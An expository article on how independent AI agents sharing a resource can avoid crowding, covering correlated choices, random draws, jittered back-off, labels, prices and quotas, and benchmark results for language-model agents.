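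where r is the return if nobody leaves, and leaving pays 1. Take N = 100, λ = 0.25 and r = 1.1. If nobody leaves, staying pays 1.1. If 40 others leave, it pays only 0.92, and the break-even point is between 26 and 27 withdrawals. So both "everyone stays" and "everyone who can leave does" are equilibria.

Anand and colleagues compared language models with Q-learning, a simpler method that learns by trial and error. When the fund's prospects were very good or very bad, both kinds of agent chose correctly. In between, the Q-learning agents settled on a common rule, while the language models formed different beliefs about what the others would do and only some of them withdrew. When each agent received a slightly different private signal about the fund's prospects, the language models formed similar beliefs and behaved much as theory predicts. When the fund could also default, past losses led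 the Q-learning agents to withdraw even when staying was the better choice.

The language models' disagreement would help them share a server, but it is a weakness here. If 80 of the fund's investors can leave and each flips a fair coin to decide, about 40 leave and receive 1, and the rest receive about 0.92. Everyone gets less than the 1.1 they would receive if all stayed.

The variance formula applies in all these settings because it depends only on how the agents' choices are correlated, not on whether the agents profit. Correlated orders move a price further than independent ones in a majority game too, so a shared screen or a shared false report is a risk in any market. Results that assume a reward for being in the minority, such as the equilibrium probabilities and the point at which a stronger model stops helping, apply less widely. For example, while a price is rising, the users of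 a popular model can all profit, which can attract more users just before they all need to sell.

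## What makes independent agents spread out?

Independent agents spread out when their choices depend on something that differs from one agent to the next. The simplest source of difference is a random number that ordinary code draws separately for each agent. Other measures slow agents down after a refusal, give them different inputs, or hand part of the decision to someone else. Some measures change average demand, some weaken the correlation between agents' choices, and a few do both.

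The last column of the table marks the measures that need a central party to number the agents, control what they see or set terms for all of them. These measures can work well, but they change the question, because the agents no longer share the resource entirely on their own.

| Measure | What it changes | What it needs | How it fails | Central party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private random draw with a fixed rule | Average demand and correlation | The right request rate | Owners gain by requesting more often | No |
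| Random delay and back-off | When refused agents return | Work that can wait | Demand stays above capacity | No |
| Switching only sometimes | Over-correction | Fairly recent information | Agents react slowly to a real failure | No |
| Different models or prompts | Correlation | Differences that affect the choice | All react to the same detail | No |
| Fixed roles | Correlation | Distinct labels and a rule for using them | The same agents always lose | Usually, to hand out labels |
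| Fewer or differently timed reports | Correlation | Control over what agents see | Agents miss real changes | Yes |
| Prices, quotas, adaptive terms | Average demand | Control over access | The operator over-corrects or overcharges | Yes |

### A random draw made by code

Each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and requests the resource if the number is below p. Language models follow this rule poorly on their own. Foster tested the six models with and without a tool that returns a random number. On average, they missed the stated probabilities by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points without the tool and by 0.9 to 3.0 points with it. The latter is about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

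When the prompt stated the probability, the models used the tool almost every time. In a game where they had to work out the probability themselves, some stopped using it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions when both options offered the same prize, but in only 7% when one prize was two or four times the other, although the equilibrium still required randomizing. An opponent who knew how Gemma 4 or three of the other models tended to play could have earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

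Foster advises prescribing the probabilities, where the owner knows them, and supplying the random number. Letting the code compare that number with the prescribed probability and act on the result is safer still, because the model can't overrule it. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, private numbers also helped most reliably when they came with a complete rule. Each copy needs its own number, so copies that start from the same saved state need different random seeds.

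Private draws make agents' choices independent, but a perfect assignment requires slightly negatively correlated choices, which agents can't produce without a message. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes a method in which each agent draws a random string and broadcasts it once. If all the strings differ, the agents can rank themselves by a fixed ordering, and at a bar with 60 places the first 60 in the ranking would go. With 100 agents and 32-bit random strings, two strings would match about once in 870,000 rounds.

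### Choosing the request rate

Suppose 100 agents share 60 places and want an overload in no more than 1% of rounds. Attendance follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, which exceeds its average by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The request probability p therefore has to satisfy

Np + 2.33 × √(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]) = C + ½,

where the ½ corrects for using a smooth curve to describe whole numbers of agents. For independent agents, ρ = 0 and the solution is p = 0.489. Average attendance is then 48.9 and the standard deviation is 5.0, so the left side is 48.9 + 11.6 = 60.5. About 11 of the 60 places, or 19%, stay idle.

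| Agents | Capacity | Pairwise correlation | p | Standard deviation | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.489 | 5.0 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 0.564 | 15.7 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.01 | 0.479 | 52.4 | 20% |

Having ten times as many independent agents cuts the relative spare capacity needed to a third, but a correlation of 0.01 between agents' demands cancels this gain. With that correlation, total demand from 1,000 agents varies as much, relative to its average, as demand from 91 independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the share of capacity left idle never falls below about 19%.

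The 20% figure relies on a normal approximation, but attendance may not stay bell-shaped when choices are correlated. Suppose the agents choose independently in 99% of rounds and all copy a single draw in the other 1%. Their correlation is also 0.01, yet leaving about 7% of capacity idle is enough to keep overloads to 1% of rounds. In more than half of those overloads, all 1,000 agents would request the 600 places. An operator therefore needs to look at the worst rounds as well as the correlation.

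Self-interested agents have a reason to request more often than these rates allow. If 99 agents request with probability 0.489, the remaining agent could request in every round and find room about 99% of the time. The plan works only if owners install the rule and leave it unchanged, or if something penalizes extra requests.

### Waiting a random time after a refusal

Agents often don't know N or C, but they do notice when a service refuses them. Exponential back-off makes an agent wait longer after each refusal. The version with random waits works as follows:

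1. The agent sends its request and stops if the service accepts it.
2. After the nth refusal, the agent computes a ceiling of Bⁿ seconds, where B is usually 2. The ceiling never goes above a fixed maximum, M.
3. It draws a random waiting time between 0 and the ceiling.
4. It tries again after that time, and gives up after a set number of refusals.

*Solving the Thundering Herd Problem* gives this rule as wait = random(0, min(M, Bⁿ)) and calls it full jitter. Jitter is engineers' term for the random part of the wait.

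Randomizing the waits matters as much as lengthening them. Suppose a service refuses 100 agents at the same instant and can then handle ten requests per second, with B = 2 and M = 20. If every agent waits the full ceiling, all 100 return after 2 seconds and ten get through. The other 90 return together 4 seconds later, then 80 return 8 seconds after that, and the last ten get through after 150 seconds. With random waits, the retries spread out, and by a rough calculation more than 90 agents get through within 14 seconds. If agents give up after three retries, 30 succeed without random waits and about 92 with them.

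The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) also warns, in *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), that clients that back off by the same rule can return in clusters. AWS tells programmers not to assume that their software backs off at all. A 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015) says that most AWS toolkits now support the randomized version. Brooker's *Jitter* (2015) applies the lesson to distributed systems in general, although the original article dealt with a particular kind of database conflict.

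Back-off can't create capacity. Aerospike, a database company, points out in *what is jitter* that back-off reduces the total work when the number of clients is limited, but mainly postpones work when new clients keep arriving. AWS notes in *Retry with backoff pattern* that it also makes users wait longer, and suggests returning a failure after a few tries. Back-off begins only after a refusal, so it can't prevent the first collision, and agents that start on a schedule also need a random delay before their first request.

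### Switching only sometimes

Random delay spreads out agents that return to one service. Agents that choose between several services have a similar problem when they all leave a crowded one together. For example, suppose 11 agents in a ring each pick one of two colors and try to differ from their neighbors. If all start red and each switches whenever it matches its neighbors, they all turn blue, then red again, forever. *LoopBench* (2025) gives language models this kind of task and leaves deterministic rules out of its comparison because they provably fail on symmetric rings. In one of its baselines, each agent updates with probability 0.3, so only some agents change in any round, which breaks the symmetry.

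Agents spread out better if their probability of moving depends on the size of the imbalance. In the example with 1,000 agents and two servers, 600 agents are on server A, which is 100 too many. If each of them moves with probability 100/600, then 100 move on average, give or take about 9. That leaves an excess of about 9 on one server. If each agent on that server then moves with probability 9/509, the excess falls to about 3. Agents that mostly stay put can therefore do much better than agents that choose a server by coin flip every round, which would leave an excess of about 16.

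This calculation needs current counts. Agents with older figures would keep correcting an excess that is already gone, so they should move less often. But moving less often also slows their response to failures, so an agent that switches with probability 0.1 in each round takes ten rounds on average to leave a server that has failed completely. Language models tend to overcorrect, as Maini and colleagues' models did when they corrected about 139% of an error, so code should also make the random draw that decides whether an agent switches.

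### Labels, lists and rules

In *Theory of Scene*'s main test, two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight objects without exchanging messages. In the competitive version, if both agents chose the same object in the same step, neither got it.

Labeling one agent Leader and the other Follower was not enough to separate the copies, because the labels didn't settle which objects belonged to whom. At temperature 0, the pair never finished in the basic test, with or without the labels. Both agents went for the most obvious object, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

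Raising the temperature did little better. Even with the study's proposed reasoning method, copies with identical prompts finished 0.7% of the time at temperature 0, 13% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. *Theory of Scene* proves that agents choosing from the same probabilities can avoid each other in the first step at most 7/8 of the time, but this limit doesn't explain the low rates. Two agents that each picked uniformly at random among the remaining objects would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. Raising the temperature failed because the copies' choices were still far from uniform.

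In the study's method, each agent works out whether the objects are already divided between the agents and whether each object needs one agent or several. The agent then puts the objects in an order that any copy of it would arrive at, and takes the share that goes with its label. With this rule, labeling the agents A0 and A1 raised success from 0.7% to 92.7% at temperature 0, and labeling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%.

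In other versions of the test, some objects required both agents at once, so random picks would usually fail. Across all versions, the method succeeded in 99.6% of runs, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted each other's choices. The method was less reliable when a single mistake could not be undone. In a shared-pool harvesting game extended to 120 rounds, half the runs in one scenario had collapsed by round 12, typically because the agents divided the whole pool in one round instead of only the half that could regrow.

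In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) compared a numbered rule with random waiting. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If every agent takes one fork and waits for the other, nobody eats, which is called a deadlock. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fairness score is 1 if all agents eat equally often and 0.2 if one agent eats every meal.

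| Instruction to the agents | Games with deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Predict what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Sometimes wait a turn or two | 0% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Even numbers take the right fork first, odd numbers the left | 0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| *Random actions, no model* | *13%* | *0.30* | *0.57* |

The numbered rule produced the most meals but shared them least equally, and the shares were the same in every game. The instruction to wait sometimes avoided deadlock but produced no more meals than random actions. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran only 20 games for each of the three added instructions, so an instruction with zero deadlocks in the table could still have a deadlock rate of up to about 16%. These agents also had an advantage over guests at Arthur's bar, because they could see whether the forks next to them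 were free.

A fixed rule can avoid permanent losers if the agents take turns, as in Cigler and Faltings's rule for sharing radio channels. Someone still has to assign the turns, unless the agents find them by trial and error.

### Different prompts and different models

Listing the objects in a different order for each agent worked almost as well as a numbered rule in the competitive version. In *Theory of Scene*, agents that didn't try to predict each other finished 41% of the time when both saw the same list, 95% when one saw it reversed, and 92% when one saw it shuffled. Each agent tends to pick what stands out in its own list, so different lists lead to different picks. This is easy to do and needs no labels, but it fails when agents have to make the same choice, where success fell from 97% to at most 1%.

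Giving agents different reasoning instructions also helped. When one agent predicted its partner's actions and the other simply acted, the pair finished 97% of the time with the roles assigned one way and 74% with them swapped. When both agents predicted, they finished 73% of the time.

Replacing one of the two Qwen agents with Gemma 4 26B helped less, raising success from 41% to 53% for agents that simply acted and from 73% to 79% for agents that predicted. Mixing models helped far more in Ballestero and colleagues' naming task, but different models can make similar choices when they all react to the same detail, such as a shared identifier.

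### Deciding what each agent sees

An operator can also weaken a shared signal by showing agents less of it. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played Arthur's bar for 20 rounds. Agents who went scored 10 if at most six went and −2 otherwise, and agents who stayed home scored 1. All agents learned the previous attendance. The operator could also add links that each let one agent see another's past choices.

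Without links that let agents see each other's choices, the group earned 192 points on average, counting later rounds slightly less. When every agent could see every other agent's choices, it earned 125. Earnings also depended on how the links were arranged. With 40 links, the group earned 163 when a few agents had most of the connections, and 110 when the links formed two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge.

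None of these results is good. Under the same scoring, the agents would have earned about 128 if they had all always stayed home and about 510 if each had flipped a fair coin. Hiding the other agents' choices therefore prevented some harm but did not make the group share well. One likely reason is that the agents still saw the attendance report. They moved away from the choices of agents they observed, but they reacted more strongly to agents they couldn't observe, probably because they were responding to the report.

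Ilami and Heydari also varied when agents received their links. When most links came late in the game instead of evenly throughout, the group's earnings fell from 196 to 155 with a budget equal to 25 constant links, and from 154 to 104 with a budget equal to 70. They treat this result as exploratory because the difference between early and late links was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The study used one small model and one crowding game, so it can't show how newer models would react.

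Earlier experiments suggest that changing the attendance report itself could help agents spread out. Mitzenmacher's jobs did better when the age of their information varied, and Ezaki and colleagues' drivers did better when only a minority saw the warning. An operator could get a similar effect by refreshing its status page at different times for different customers, but customers with older figures would also learn later about a real outage.

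### Prices, quotas and a bar that adapts

A price can remove the incentive to request too often. Take the version of the bar that scores an uncrowded evening as +1 and a crowded one as −1, with an entry fee of 0.96. If everyone goes with probability 0.5, the chance of finding room is 98%, so an evening is worth about 0.96 before the fee and a guest gains nothing by going more often. Without the fee, each guest would go with probability close to 0.6 in equilibrium, and the bar would be overcrowded nearly half the time.

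The fee raises the total payoff in equilibrium from zero to about 48 points per round, but the bar collects all of it. The guests gain only if the bar shares out the money regardless of who came. With a uniform fee, guests also still choose at random whether to go, so attendance varies as much as with independent coin flips. In practice, agents' tasks differ in value, and a price lets the more urgent ones go first.

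Polenakis and colleagues model a bar that learns to set such prices. The bar forecasts attendance from past prices and crowds, then chooses a discount to maximize its long-run profit. Guests, who see only some of the other people at the bar, update their expectations and respond to the price. Payments only move money from guests to the bar, so the total benefit depends on attendance alone. Better prices can bring attendance closer to the best level, but a bar without competitors may charge too much and keep too many people out.

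The two kinds of learning can also interfere with each other. A large discount fills the bar, the crowd puts people off, attendance falls, and the bar offers another discount. Polenakis and colleagues expect slow learning on both sides to settle and fast learning to oscillate or become chaotic, much like agents that over-correct between two servers. They offer no proof of convergence and no data, so the size of this risk is unclear.

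Quotas limit average demand without using a price. If each of 100 agents may make six requests in every ten rounds, average demand can't exceed 60 requests per round, but all 100 may still use their quotas in the same six rounds. An operator can prevent this by also assigning the rounds, as in a booking system. This fills the bar exactly to capacity each round but leaves the agents no decisions to coordinate.

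### Testing a population before deployment

An operator can test most of this in a simulation before real agents use the service. The table shows the expected results for 100 independent agents with p = 0.49 and 60 places over 200 rounds. Volatility is calculated by treating a request as 1 and no request as 0.

| Measure | Expected from independent coins | Likely cause of a worse result |
|---|---|---|
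| Mean request rate | 49% | Agents ignore the rule, or the rule has the wrong p |
| Pairwise correlation | 0, give or take 0.001 | Agents react alike to something they all see |
| Volatility | 0.25, give or take 0.025 | The same correlation, seen in total demand |
| Rounds in which each agent gets a place | 38% to 60% for nearly all agents | Some agents hold back or back off too much |

For the population as a whole, the correlation follows from the volatility:

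ρ = [volatility / (p(1 − p)) − 1] / (N − 1).

Calculating it separately for each model, prompt or owner shows which agents move together.

The test has to vary the information all agents see. Copies that read the same unchanging prompt will look independent even if they would all switch at the first outage notice, because their choices become correlated when their probabilities change together. The simulation should include outages, recoveries, stale reports and refusals, as well as the retry software the agents will actually use.

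Correlation is also easier to detect in larger groups. With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the variance of demand, which the operator can clearly detect in 200 rounds. With ten agents, the same correlation adds only 9%, and the operator would need about 1,000 rounds to tell it apart from chance. If agents learn during the game, successive rounds are not independent, so the test needs even more rounds.

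Copies of a model can all request a resource at once even when their mean request rate looks right. Foster recommends checking, before deployment, how often a model chooses each option. A model that mostly alternates between two equally likely options would pass this check even if all its copies alternated in step. Five of Foster's six models mostly alternated in this way after seeing their own past choices.

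Average service can mislead in the same way. Over 200 rounds, an agent that gets a place every second round has the same 50% rate as one that gets nothing for 100 rounds and then a place in each of the next 100. The second agent's owner may miss a deadline during the first 100 rounds, so the test should also record each agent's longest wait.
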